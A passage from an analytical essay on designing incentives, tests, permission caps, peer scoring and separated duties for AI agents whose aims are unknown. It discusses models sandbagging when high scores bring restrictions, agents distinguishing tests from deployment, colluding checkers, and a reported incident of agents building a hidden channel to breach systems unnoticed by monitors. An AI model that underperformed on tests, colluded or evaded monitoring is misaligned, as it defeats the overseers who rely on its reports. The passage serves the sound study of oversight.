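Huang and colleagues found that, with enforced contracts, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents was 60 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 in the stag hunt. In the simple versions, where the contract could cover everything that mattered, the gap was 16 points in both games and not statistically significant. The theory predicts this pattern, although the 16-point gap could still be real. Enforcement made selfish agents cooperate in 82 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas with hidden effort,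 but they put in less effort.

These percentages count how often the agents reached the best outcome, not how much of the possible welfare they obtained, so they make the loss look larger than it was. Selfish agents under enforced contracts earned on average 63 per cent of what prosocial agents earned without a contract in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87 per cent in the stag hunt.

Huang and colleagues' payoff formulas suggest that self-interest need not have caused even that large a loss. In one game that fits these formulas, two cooperating agents get 10 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, the shirker gets 12 and the worker 7. Once a contract enforces cooperation, it is an equilibrium for one agent to work hard and the other to shirk, because the worker would drop from 7 to 6 by shirking too, and the shirker would drop from 12 to 10 by working. Their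 total is 19 out of a possible 20, so the theorem's gap is only 1 in this game. Most of the loss in the experiment must have come from agents that failed to reach such an equilibrium, or from contracts that failed to secure cooperation.

Most users do not tell their agents to be selfish, so the agents that received neither instruction are more interesting than the selfish ones. Without a contract, they reached the best outcome in only 9 per cent of games. Huang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from how such agents played the simple games without a contract, and got values near zero for every model except GPT-4o, which had also been the cooperative exception in *CoopEval*. They conclude that the other four would not close the gap without explicit prosocial instructions. But with an unenforced contract that could not mention effort, the uninstructed agents reached the best outcome in 89 per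 cent of games, and Gemma's rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

Concern for total welfare does not explain this, since it would have shown up without a contract too. The models seem to have read the agreement generously and acted on its purpose. A sample prompt told the agent to honour its commitment, so this may have been obedience, but the agents obeyed in a matter that their agreement left out. That is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped for with the vase. It suggests that a value-neutral agent that understands agreements well might fill many of their gaps, at least while nothing pushes it towards selfishness. Enforcing the contract did not help these agents. In the stag hunt, they reached the best outcome 82 per cent of the time with enforcement and 94 per cent without. The difference may be chance, though incentives sometimes weaken people's own motives too.

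### Five agents and a pond

Huang and colleagues also ran 900 simulations of a shared fishery, based on an earlier test called GovSim. Five agents fish from a pond that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Together, the agents can safely take 50 tons a month, or 600 a year. In half the runs, the growth rate varied unpredictably, so no contract could specify the safe catch in advance.

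Increasing the number of prosocial agents from none to five, the full range tested, raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the fishery going about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added only about 30 tons. Enforced contracts made the fishery last longer but did not raise the catch, and where growth was predictable they lowered it by about 28 tons.

That last result has little to do with the theorem. With predictable growth, the agents could have written a simple contract limiting everyone to 10 tons a month, and enforced it even on selfish members. Instead they often set limits far too low, then kept them after the danger had passed. One group of GPT-4o agents agreed on 1.5 tons each until the stock recovered to 75. When an enforced contract was clearly wasteful, agents renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds. Even prosocial agents sometimes lacked the competence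 to write a good rule. In one set of five runs with unpredictable growth, all-prosocial groups of GPT-4o agents never emptied the pond, but in three of the runs they caught only about one ton each.

Selfish agents still tried to exceed the limit in 28.2 per cent of rounds under enforced contracts, compared with 38.7 per cent under unenforced ones. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that enforcement reduces the intent to defect without removing it. But the software cut excessive catches down to the limit, so an agent lost nothing by asking for too much unless the contract added a penalty.

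A smaller test with Grok alone isolated the effect of expecting enforcement. The two conditions differed only in what Grok was told about enforcement. In the simple games, violations fell from 27 to 4 per cent when Grok expected the contract to be enforced. In the fishery they fell from 85 to 51 per cent, even though the contract's limit of 3 tons a person was so low that breaking it was not necessarily greedy.

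### One selfish agent among the generous

The experiments support prosocial values less strongly than the near-perfect scores suggest. The researchers made agents prosocial by telling them to maximize the group's total, then scored them mainly on that total. In the fishery, they even told an agent in the prompt that its reward would be the whole group's catch. Unsurprisingly, competent models told to maximize a number produce more of it than models told to maximize something else. Such an agent may not care about the others at all. It could be value-neutral and following a well-chosen instruction, in which case a different instruction would make it selfish.

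The instruction also suited these games unusually well. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing total welfare can be unfair, and that they chose games in which the best total was also fair and good for each agent. In other settings, an agent that cared only about the total might sacrifice one person if others gained slightly more than that person lost.

A bigger practical problem is that prosocial agents are easy to exploit. In the programming example, if A is prosocial and B is selfish, A works hard and B does not, so A gets 1 and B gets 5. The total of 6 is better than the 4 that two selfish agents produce, but A's owner would have earned 2 with a selfish agent. If B is prosocial, A's owner earns 4 with a prosocial agent and 5 with a selfish one. So an owner who cares only about profit should choose a selfish agent whatever the other owner does. The social dilemma is now between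 the owners rather than the agents. Huang and colleagues prove that every agent gains in a strict dilemma when all cooperate, but that doesn't give any single owner a reason to be the first to choose a prosocial agent.

Prosocial agents could refuse to deal with selfish ones. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* reports that in experiments by Fu and colleagues (2025), cooperation in public goods games rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when language-model agents had reputations and could cut links with defectors. This works only after someone notices the defection, which is harder when an agent defects by putting in less effort.

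Huang and colleagues would rather check an agent's character before dealing with it. Software agents, unlike people, could in principle show one another their code or instructions. But a prompt that asks for prosocial behaviour doesn't prove that the agent will behave that way. A company could show a partner that prompt and run its agent on a different one, or train the model to ignore it. A contract that required prosocial agents would then have the same weakness as a contract that required effort, unless someone devised a test that a selfish agent would fail even when trying to pass.

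## Tests and permissions for agents whose abilities and aims are unknown

A company that cannot confirm an agent's character can still limit what the agent may do and test it before loosening the limits. But the right amount of freedom depends on the agent's aims and abilities, and the company may know neither. A clever agent may also realize that its test results will determine how much freedom it gets.

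People often hand decisions to agents whose aims differ from theirs. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the example of a financial adviser, who may be worth hiring for his knowledge of investing even though his clients would rather not pay his fees. They prove that a person should hand over every possible decision to an agent only if she would agree with it about every choice once she knew its beliefs and values. Otherwise they would disagree about some pair of options, and those might be the only two available. The standard for handing over one kind of decision is much lower, because better knowledge can make up for worse aims. But a more capable agent may also get into situations the person would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, so good judgement alone does not make it safe to use.

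### The best limit on a biased agent

Suppose the hospital's AI buyer decides each month how much of a million-dollar fund to spend on emergency supplies. The right amount, in millions of dollars, is $\theta$, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The buyer can work out $\theta$, but the hospital cannot. If the buyer spends $a$, the hospital loses $(a-\theta)^2$, so large mistakes are much worse than small ones. The buyer would like to spend $\theta+b$, where $b$ is its bias. The hospital can forbid some amounts but cannot reward or fine the buyer.

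A buyer with full freedom spends $\theta+b$, and the hospital loses $b^2$. If the hospital ignores the buyer and spends half a million every month, it loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. A cap $c$ lies between these two policies. The buyer spends $\theta+b$ when that is below the cap and $c$ when it is not, so the cap binds whenever $\theta$ exceeds $c-b$. The hospital's average loss is

$$L(c) = (c-b)\,b^2 + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = c\,b^2 + \frac{(1-c)^3}{3} - \frac{2b^3}{3}.$$

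Its derivative is $b^2-(1-c)^2$, which is zero at $c = 1-b$. With that cap, the loss is

$$b^2 - \frac{4b^3}{3}.$$

If $b$ is 0.2, the best cap is 800,000 dollars. This cap binds when the right amount is above 600,000. The right amount averages 800,000 in those months, so the cap equals the hospital's best guess. The loss is about 0.029, compared with 0.04 under full freedom and 0.083 with fixed spending.

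The best cap falls as the bias grows. At $b=0.5$ it is half a million, and the buyer never wants to spend less than that, so it spends exactly the cap every month. The loss is again 1/12. The buyer still knows precisely what the hospital needs, but the hospital no longer benefits from that knowledge.

Rewards would change this. If the hospital could charge the buyer $2b$ for each unit it spent, the buyer would maximize $-(a-\theta-b)^2-2ba$ and choose $a=\theta$. A designer who knows the agent's bias and controls something the agent cares about can therefore correct the bias completely. Cases where the designer lacks that knowledge or control are harder.

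### Ability can be hidden but not faked

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a general theory of cases where the designer is uncertain about every part of an agent's type: its preferences, the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain. Tests help because a model that cannot solve hard problems cannot pass a test of them, so a good score proves a minimum level of ability. A bad score proves very little, since a capable model can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

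Bergemann and colleagues use this asymmetry to derive a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design. Suppose a designer has a scheme of tests, interviews and permissions, and each type of agent has worked out its best strategy. The designer could instead ask the agent for its type, then give it the instructions and rewards that the reported type's strategy would have led to. The agent cannot gain by lying, because it could already have imitated that type under the old scheme, and its own strategy was at least as good. Any outcome the designer can achieve is therefore also achievable with a scheme in which every agent does best by reporting its type honestly and obeying.

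This means that a designer can restrict her search to schemes in which agents do best by being honest. It does not imply that agents are honest. Such a scheme must also deter an agent from pretending to be weak to get loose permissions and then using its full ability. A "report" can be any behaviour that affects how the designer later treats the agent, including a test score, a record from a trial period or conduct during training.

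To see what tests can achieve, suppose the hospital's buyer is equally likely to be one of two types. The less able type can arrange at most $900,000 of purchases a month, and the more able type can arrange $1 million. One type has a bias of 0.1 and the other 0.3, so the hospital would like to cap them at 0.9 and 0.7 respectively.

| | Best caps if the hospital knew the type | Best caps using a test | Average loss |
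|---|---|---|---|
| **Abler type is less biased** | less able 0.7, abler 0.9 | less able 0.7, abler 0.9 | 0.031 |
| **Abler type is more biased** | less able 0.9, abler 0.7 | 0.776 for both | 0.033 |

If the abler type is less biased, the hospital can set a looser cap for an agent that passes the test. The abler type wants to pass and the other cannot, so the hospital does as well as if it knew the type from the start. If the abler type is more biased, the hospital would like to set a tighter cap after a high score, but then the abler type would fail on purpose. The hospital can do no better than set one cap for both types, so it gains nothing from testing. The extra loss from not knowing the type is small here, but with biases of 0 and 0.5 the hospital would lose about 0.042 if it knew the type and 0.054 with a single cap.

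Bergemann and colleagues prove the general result for a continuous range of abilities. The cap can never fall as demonstrated ability rises. Testing achieves as much as knowing the agent's type if bias always falls with ability, but achieves nothing if bias always rises. If agents of middling ability are the most biased, the designer may have to give a range of types the same cap, but can still raise it for those that show exceptional ability.

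Nobody knows which case applies to AI. Byrnes, who expects very capable agents to become ruthless, would presumably choose the second case. The leading AI companies' safety policies require stricter safeguards for models that show more dangerous abilities. This is sensible if the models are honest, but it gives a strategic model a reason to do badly on tests of those abilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alexander Meinke and colleagues in which models underperformed when they learned that a high score would lead to restrictions or removal of the ability.

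The bleak result for the second case assumes that failing a test costs the agent nothing. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* analyses an agent that loses $\tfrac12(\eta-x)^2$ when its ability is $\eta$ and it scores only $x$. The agent values deployment at $B$, each point of score lowers its chance of deployment by $\nu$, and the designer uses the score with probability $\omega$. Leaving aside discounting, the agent's best score is

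$$x = \eta - B\,\omega\,\nu.$$

If $B$ is 2 and $\nu$ is 0.1, the agent scores 0.2 below its ability when the designer always uses the score, and 0.1 below when she uses it half the time. Relying more on the test therefore makes it less accurate. But when she always uses the score, every agent with ability above 0.2 understates its ability by 0.2, so a designer who knew $B$ could recover the true ability by adding 0.2 to the score. Tests can thus reveal ability even when high scores bring restrictions, provided that the agent has a strong enough reason to avoid failing. However, $B$ is part of what the agent wants, which the designer does not know.

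### Less bias or more predictable bias

When a test cannot separate the types, the designer has to choose a single cap for an unknown bias. Bergemann and colleagues show that, as long as no possible bias is larger than the resulting cap, the best choice is

$$c = 1-\sqrt{\bar b^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $\bar b$ is the average bias and $\sigma^2$ its variance. This is the formula that gave 0.776 for the two buyers. A developer could loosen the cap either by making agents less biased on average or by making their bias more predictable, which Bergemann and colleagues call interpretability. For setting the cap, these are perfect substitutes, but they have different effects on the human's loss.

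| Average bias | Loss if the bias is certain | Loss if it is equally likely to be 0.1 higher or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.073 |

Unpredictability does harm when the average bias is 0.2 but helps slightly when it is 0.4. In the second case, the human gains a lot if the agent turns out to be less biased than average, and the cap limits the damage if it is more biased. More generally, predictability and alignment each become more valuable as the other improves, because better-aligned agents have more freedom to lose if their bias is unpredictable.

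Studying an agent, even a badly biased one, cannot hurt a designer who is free to ignore what she learns. The second row does not show otherwise, because it compares two ways of training an agent, one of which gives more variable results. If the designer could find out whether a particular agent's bias was 0.3 or 0.5, she could set its cap accordingly, and her average loss would fall from 0.073 to 0.069.

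Permissions can also cover what an agent knows. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a hospital that knows 40 per cent of its patients need a risky treatment. Treating somebody who needs it is worth 1, and treating somebody who does not is worth −1, so without more information the hospital does best to treat nobody. The hospital then gives an AI system data on a trait that divides patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and asks how the trait is related to need. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, the system reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. But a hostile system with the same data could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. The hospital cannot detect the lie, because two-thirds of 60 per cent is the 40 per cent it expects. It treats the larger group, none of whom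 need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

The hospital can limit this danger by revealing only a trait that picks out a few patients. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the trait picks out 1 per cent, the system cannot persuade the hospital to treat the other 99 per cent, because the hospital knows from the overall rate that most of them don't need it. At most one patient in a hundred gets the wrong treatment. The restriction reduces the possible benefit by just as much as the possible harm, and it doesn't make benefit any more likely.

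### Agents that score each other

A designer who has two agents and can't check either may still be able to reward honesty through peer scoring, which rewards each agent based on how well its report predicts the other's.

Suppose two AI agents review a program that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is sound, neither finds a flaw. If it is flawed, exactly one of them finds the flaw, and each is equally likely to do so. Both agents want to approve every program, but the human wants to approve only the sound ones. The scores below are the ones Bergemann and colleagues use in an example with this structure, scaled to whole numbers.

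| Agent's report | Other agent reports no flaw | Other agent reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **No flaw** | 7 | 1 |
| **Flaw** | 9 | −9 |

An agent that has found the flaw knows that the other has not, so it gets 9 by reporting it and 7 by hiding it. An agent that has found nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has found nothing either, so it expects 5 from reporting no flaw and 3 from inventing one. In both cases, an agent does better by being honest if the other agent is honest. The designer also subtracts whatever an agent gains from approving a program, and blocks approval unless both report no flaw. She gets the right decision every time without inspecting a program.

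Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with a limited number of possible types, this method can make agents carry out any plan within their abilities, as long as different types make different predictions about the others and the designer can make the scores as large as necessary. They also cite experiments by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2026), in which training with peer scores restored most of the accuracy that a language model had lost when it was trained to deceive.

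If types vary continuously, the guarantee fails for small lies. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* shows why. An agent that misreports its type by a small amount $h$ changes its prediction only slightly, which lowers a smooth quadratic score by an amount proportional to $h^2$, while its gain from lying may be proportional to $h$. In that case, the gain exceeds the loss for any small enough lie. For example, if the gain is $0.1h$ and the loss is $100h^2$, the agent benefits from any lie smaller than 0.001. Scaling up the scores makes the beneficial lies smaller but never eliminates them, which many designers could accept.

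Collusion is a more serious problem. In the example, honest agents average 6 points each. If both always reported no flaw, they would get 7 each and the human would approve every flawed program. Either agent could then get 9 by reporting a flaw, but agents that deal with each other repeatedly may be able to keep to the agreement. A bad equilibrium also exists without any agreement, where one agent always reports a flaw and the other never does. They score 9 and 1, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, and the human never approves anything.

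Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work, but it is already a practical concern. On the blog Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents turned an internal software tool into a hidden communications channel. They coordinated for about three months and breached systems belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, while the people supposed to be monitoring them knew little about it.

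### A weak monitor with its own bias

The designer might instead put one AI system in charge of another. Suppose a weak monitor can detect the buyer's bias $b$, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but cannot work out the right amount $\theta$. The monitor has its own bias, $w$, and wants the buyer to spend $\theta+w$.

Bergemann and colleagues compare three levels of authority. The monitor may approve or reject the buyer, with half a million as the fixed alternative; choose which amounts to permit; or set the buyer's rewards. If it sets the rewards, it makes the buyer spend exactly $\theta+w$, and the human loses $w^2$. More authority always benefits the monitor but may not benefit the human. Suppose $w$ is 0.1 and the buyer's bias is either 0 or 0.3. If the probability of a biased buyer is below about 9 per cent, the human should let the monitor only approve or reject. Between about 9 and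 12 per cent, she should let it choose the permitted amounts, and above that, she should let it set rewards.

She can do better by restricting which rewards the monitor may choose. The monitor reports the buyer's bias as $\hat b$, and the buyer then pays $2\hat b$ for each unit it spends. An honest report cancels the bias exactly. But a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would like to understate the buyer's bias by 0.1, so the buyer keeps overspending by the amount the monitor prefers.

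To prevent this, the designer allows the buyer two extreme actions, such as spending 1.8 million dollars or selling 800,000 dollars' worth of supplies that the hospital needs. She sets the rewards so that the buyer avoids both after an honest report. If the monitor understates the bias by 0.1, the buyer will want to spend more than a million dollars in one month out of ten, and in those months it will spend 1.8 million. The monitor, with its bias of 0.1, loses 0.056 by lying and only 0.01 by being honest. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a menu of this kind makes honesty the monitor's only best choice and makes the buyer spend exactly the right amount. The designer does not need to know the monitor's bias, only a limit on how large it could be.

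A monitor that is biased and weaker than the agent it checks can in principle secure the best possible outcome, but the proof assumes that the monitor measures the buyer's bias perfectly. The design deters lies by making false reports cause accidents, so honest mistakes cause them too. If an honest monitor is wrong by 0.05 in either direction, the buyer takes an extreme action in one month out of twenty, and the human's average loss is 0.036. When the bias is 0.2, a simple cap does better, with a loss of 0.029.

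### Rewards, promises and changing aims

The most favourable of these results depend on rewards that the agent cares about and the designer can set freely. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for an AI system need not cost money. That is reasonable during training, but an agent already in use may not care about rewards or fines.

Limited rewards are still useful. Suppose a charge of 0.4 per unit would correct a buyer's bias of 0.2, but the designer can charge only 0.2. The buyer then overspends by 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 even without a cap. Peer scoring also relies on unlimited penalties for disobedience, but a designer who controls the software can often block the forbidden action instead.

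The designer must also keep her promises. This is easy when abler agents are less biased, because the cap she promised for each score is the one she would choose once she knew the agent's type. It is much harder with the biased monitor, because she must let the buyer spend $1.8 million when the monitor lies. If the monitor expects her to step in, the threat no longer deters lying.

Finally, the agent's aims have to be the same at work as in the test. Bergemann and colleagues accept that a model's measured preferences can depend on its prompt, and say their results can be read as holding for a given prompt. They cite Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that a larger model's choices are more consistent with one another. But a buyer could make consistent choices under each prompt and still have a bias of 0.1 under the hospital's instructions and 0.3 after reading a supplier's email.

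Kiesling's main objection is that testing an agent and then deploying it provides only one, slow round of feedback. She prefers systems that correct themselves continuously, and describes an electricity market in which household devices bid for power every few minutes. When demand approaches the capacity of the local lines, the price rises and the devices use less. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, this cut peak demand by 15 to 17 per cent. The comparison is less helpful for hidden aims, because there is no meter for an agent's bias as there is for a device's power use. She also objects, more convincingly, that the theory assumes a designer with fixed beliefs and does not specify who may change the rules when those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

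### Tests that look like the real task

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what tests can achieve when the designer can neither reward the agent nor restrict it once it is at work. She can only decide whether to deploy it. The agent is either aligned, and always acts well, or misaligned. Once deployed, a misaligned agent gains $R$ by acting badly and loses 1 by acting well. It gets 0 if the designer never deploys it.

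If a misaligned agent can tell a test from the real task, it will act well in every test and badly afterwards, so the tests are useless. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the tests look exactly like the task and that the agent cannot remember earlier tests, which game theorists call imperfect recall. It would be strange to require a human employee to forget earlier tests, but a developer can run fresh copies of an AI system as often as she likes.

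The agent now has to act well with the same probability $p$ every time, because it never knows where it is. Suppose the designer runs $N$ tests and deploys the agent only if it acts well in all of them. If a misaligned agent always acts badly, she never deploys it. If it always acts well, she deploys it and it loses 1. Its expected payoff is

$$p^N\big[(1-p)R - p\big],$$

which is highest at

$$p = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot\frac{R}{R+1}.$$

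If $R$ is 4, the agent passes a single test 40 per cent of the time, ten tests about 4 per cent of the time, and thirty tests about once in 2,000 attempts. It acts well more often as the number of tests grows, but never more than 80 per cent of the time, because above that level it would gain nothing from being deployed. With enough tests, it will almost certainly fail at least one and reveal itself.

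The same uncertainty also improves the behaviour of agents that pass the tests. Suppose the human gains 1 from a good act and loses 1 from a bad one. She could announce that she will run a large number of tests and deploy any agent that meets a pass mark of just under 80 per cent good acts. A misaligned agent would then act well slightly more often than the pass mark requires, both in the tests and at work. The human would gain about 0.6 from deploying it, more than she would gain by rejecting it. This approach suits tasks where a bad act does limited harm. If one bad act could be a disaster, she should reject every misaligned agent she can identify.

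The designer can screen out misaligned agents without committing to a policy in advance, but she must commit to one to benefit from a misaligned agent's good behaviour. Without that commitment, if she were glad to deploy an agent she knew to be misaligned, she would deploy it whatever it did in the tests, and it would have no reason to behave well.

The designer can also create uncertainty by choosing the number of tests at random, while letting the agent remember everything. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, a misaligned agent does best to act badly at the first opportunity, which is a test 99 per cent of the time. But the designer must be willing to deploy an untested agent once in a hundred cases. Chen and colleagues prove that if she cannot commit to doing so, tests of an agent that remembers them are useless.

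Screening can still work in the long run when the agent has some evidence about whether it is being tested, provided that every clue it might see at work also appears in the tests with at least some minimum probability. Suppose a clue is always present in the real task but appears in only 1 per cent of the tests. The agent can act well whenever the clue is missing and risk acting badly only when it is present. With $R$ at 4, it would pass a thousand such tests about 5 per cent of the time, which makes them roughly as effective as ten perfect tests.

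Tests are weakest against a patient agent, which waits for a single large opportunity to misbehave. If one bad act is worth a thousand times what the agent gives up by acting well once, so that $R$ is 1,000, it takes about 2,000 perfect tests to reduce its chance of passing to 5 per cent. An aligned agent that makes an honest mistake once in a hundred tries would almost never pass all 2,000. Allowing a few failures would work well against an agent with $R$ at 4, which misbehaves at least a fifth of the time. But the patient agent is willing to act well 99.9 per cent of the time, which is a better record than the aligned agent's.

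Chen and colleagues also note that the designer must be able to simulate the task convincingly and judge the results. The designer can do both for a mathematical proof but may be able to do neither for a long business plan. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that much safety testing already relies on agents being unable to tell a simulation from the real world. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats the same condition as characteristic of a well-designed evaluation.

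Current models do not fully meet this condition. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use far better than chance. They also cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 5 can tell the two apart when asked, though it rarely mentions this in more realistic tests. The scheme can still work when an agent guesses better than chance, because the designer can run more tests, but it fails if real use contains a clue that never appears in any test. The most consequential decisions are likely to come with such clues. A developer can imitate an invoice perfectly, but would find it much harder to simulate control of a power grid if the agent can check whether the lights went out.

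## Dividing work among agents that check each other

If no test can show what an agent would do in control of a power grid, the grid's owner can avoid giving any single agent that much control. Banks do this with their employees through a rule called separation of duties. Nobody has all the information or authority needed to do serious harm, and each person checks part of another's work. The hospital could have one AI agent order surgical gloves, another confirm that they arrived, and a third pay the invoice only if the order and the delivery match. If the ordering agent invented a supplier to steal money, the third agent would refuse to pay unless the second falsely confirmed a delivery.

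The same arrangement can catch honest mistakes, since one agent may notice what another misread. Neither benefit requires the agents to care about the hospital, but both are lost if the agents fail together.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two agents check every invoice, and each misses 10 per cent of the errors. If their misses are independent, one agent misses 10 per cent of the errors that the other let through, so together they miss only 1 per cent. If they always miss the same errors, together they still miss 10 per cent, and the hospital gains nothing by running both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If the checkers miss errors at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

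$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For the two invoice checkers, this comes to $0.01+0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.25 raises the share from 1 to 3.3 per cent, and one of 0.5 raises it to 5.5 per cent.

More checkers don't help much if some errors get past all of them. Suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of errors, including 3 per cent that every checker misses, and that their other misses are independent. Two checkers together then miss 3.5 per cent of errors and three miss just over 3 per cent, but a hundred would still miss 3 per cent.

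Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors. They have the same internal settings, so if one copy has learned to misread an abbreviation, they all have. Given the same invoice and instructions, they differ only through the randomness in how they choose words. Models also tend to rate their own text more highly, which is a problem when one copy checks another's work. The nearest direct evidence is from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which two closely related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both got a question wrong. Models from the same developer generally shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

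An obvious remedy is to use models from different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. The majority was right 72 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for human judges was 5.8 votes.

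Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models from five families on claims the researchers knew to be true or false, mostly by applying simple classifiers to each model's internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9 per cent compared with 9.8), and with another kind of classifier it was slightly higher. Across individual pairs, this share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent. The researchers conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

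That conclusion may depend on how often the models were wrong. The classifiers accepted about a fifth of false claims, so two of them would often have accepted the same false claim by chance. Independence matters much more when the checkers are very good. If two independent checkers each miss 1 per cent of errors, they both miss the same error 0.01 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises this to 0.31 per cent, about thirty times as much.

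How an organization combines its checkers' opinions also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. A dissenting model is therefore often worth hearing, and a hospital might do better to send every disagreement to a person than to count votes. This would produce more false alarms, since two independent checkers that each object to 10 per cent of good invoices will together hold up 19 per cent.

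Agreement is harder to use, because two models that agree may both be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models label both statements true, they must share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. But the test misses models that consistently give the same wrong answers.

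### Building large tasks from small services

Separation of duties usually divides a job that one person could do. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed dividing jobs that might otherwise call for a single very capable AI agent. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Drexler argued that the main safety concern comes from large collections of AI services rather than one agent. One service might model the world, another make plans and a third choose among them. Together the services could be very competent, even if each had only limited resources and a short-term goal.

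The hospital could split its buyer into several such services. One forecasts how many gloves the wards will use, another lists suppliers, a third compares prices and a fourth places the order. The forecasting service has no use for money and no task that lasts beyond the forecast, so it has little reason to resist shutdown or gather power. The hospital may therefore not need to know much about its deeper aims. The service is close to the value-neutral agent described at the start, but this depends on giving it a small job rather than carefully training its character.

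Harm can come from the combination of services. If the hospital asks only for the lowest price, every service can do its job correctly and the wards will still get gloves that tear. Somebody has to know what the whole system is for, but a service with that knowledge and the power to direct the others would begin to look like the single agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Drexler's framework also allows services to develop and train other services, so the system could change in ways its designers did not plan.

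### A team designed for checking

Copies of one model can still fail in different ways if they see different information and look for different faults. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) used this idea to build a system of seven agents that writes documents. All seven run on Claude 4.5 models, and three of the agents write and check the documents.

The Composer writes a draft from source documents. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and returns it if any claim lacks support. The Critic then scores the draft out of 100, as a journal reviewer might, and returns it if the score is below 85. The Composer sees the sources and both checkers' comments but cannot approve its own work. The Critic sees the draft and the assignment but not the sources, because Waites thinks a reviewer who knows the evidence may be convinced by an argument that the draft doesn't make properly.

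Human organizations also withhold information in this way. Journals hide authors' names from reviewers, and banks bar staff who advise companies from talking to staff who trade those companies' shares. But a reviewer can still look up the author, whereas the Critic cannot open the source documents because it has no software function for doing so.

Waites ran 474 small projects in early 2026, of which 327 finished, at an average cost of 29 cents each. The Corroborator examined 733 documents and found unsupported claims in 52 per cent. In one series about the system's own features, it rejected six drafts in a row. One of them claimed that agents routinely used stored notes to find earlier work, but the evidence showed only one case, in which a user had told them to. Across the 98 projects with complete reviews and scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of 25 points between the first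 draft and the last.

In another project, the system had to write a literature review from a search transcript that contained little more than titles and snippets. The Composer first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. The Composer then asked for clarification, and on the third attempt it produced a plain list of papers, which the Critic scored at 28. On the fourth, it refused to invent a review and offered four alternatives, and the Critic scored this response at 85. Waites argues that the checks made honesty the best strategy and that nobody had instructed the system to behave this way, but the Composer's instructions explicitly forbade fabrication. The checks may therefore have helped it follow that instruction, but they did not produce honesty without one.

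It is also unclear how good the checks were. Only 167 of the projects have any verdict from the Corroborator, and Waites did not compare its verdicts with those of human experts. The nearly even split between passes and failures, which Waites takes as a sign of real judgement, is weak evidence because random verdicts would produce the same split. The rising scores are also weak evidence, because the Composer was revising its drafts to satisfy the agent that scored them.

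The study's main limitation is that it had no control condition. Waites acknowledges this and proposes comparing the system with a single agent that does every job, and with a version in which the Critic can open the sources but is told not to. Without those comparisons, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the roles and how much from letting a good model revise its work four or five times.

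### A team designed for output

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with an organization of agents running on the same model, giving both the same tasks. The five models, all from 2025, were Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

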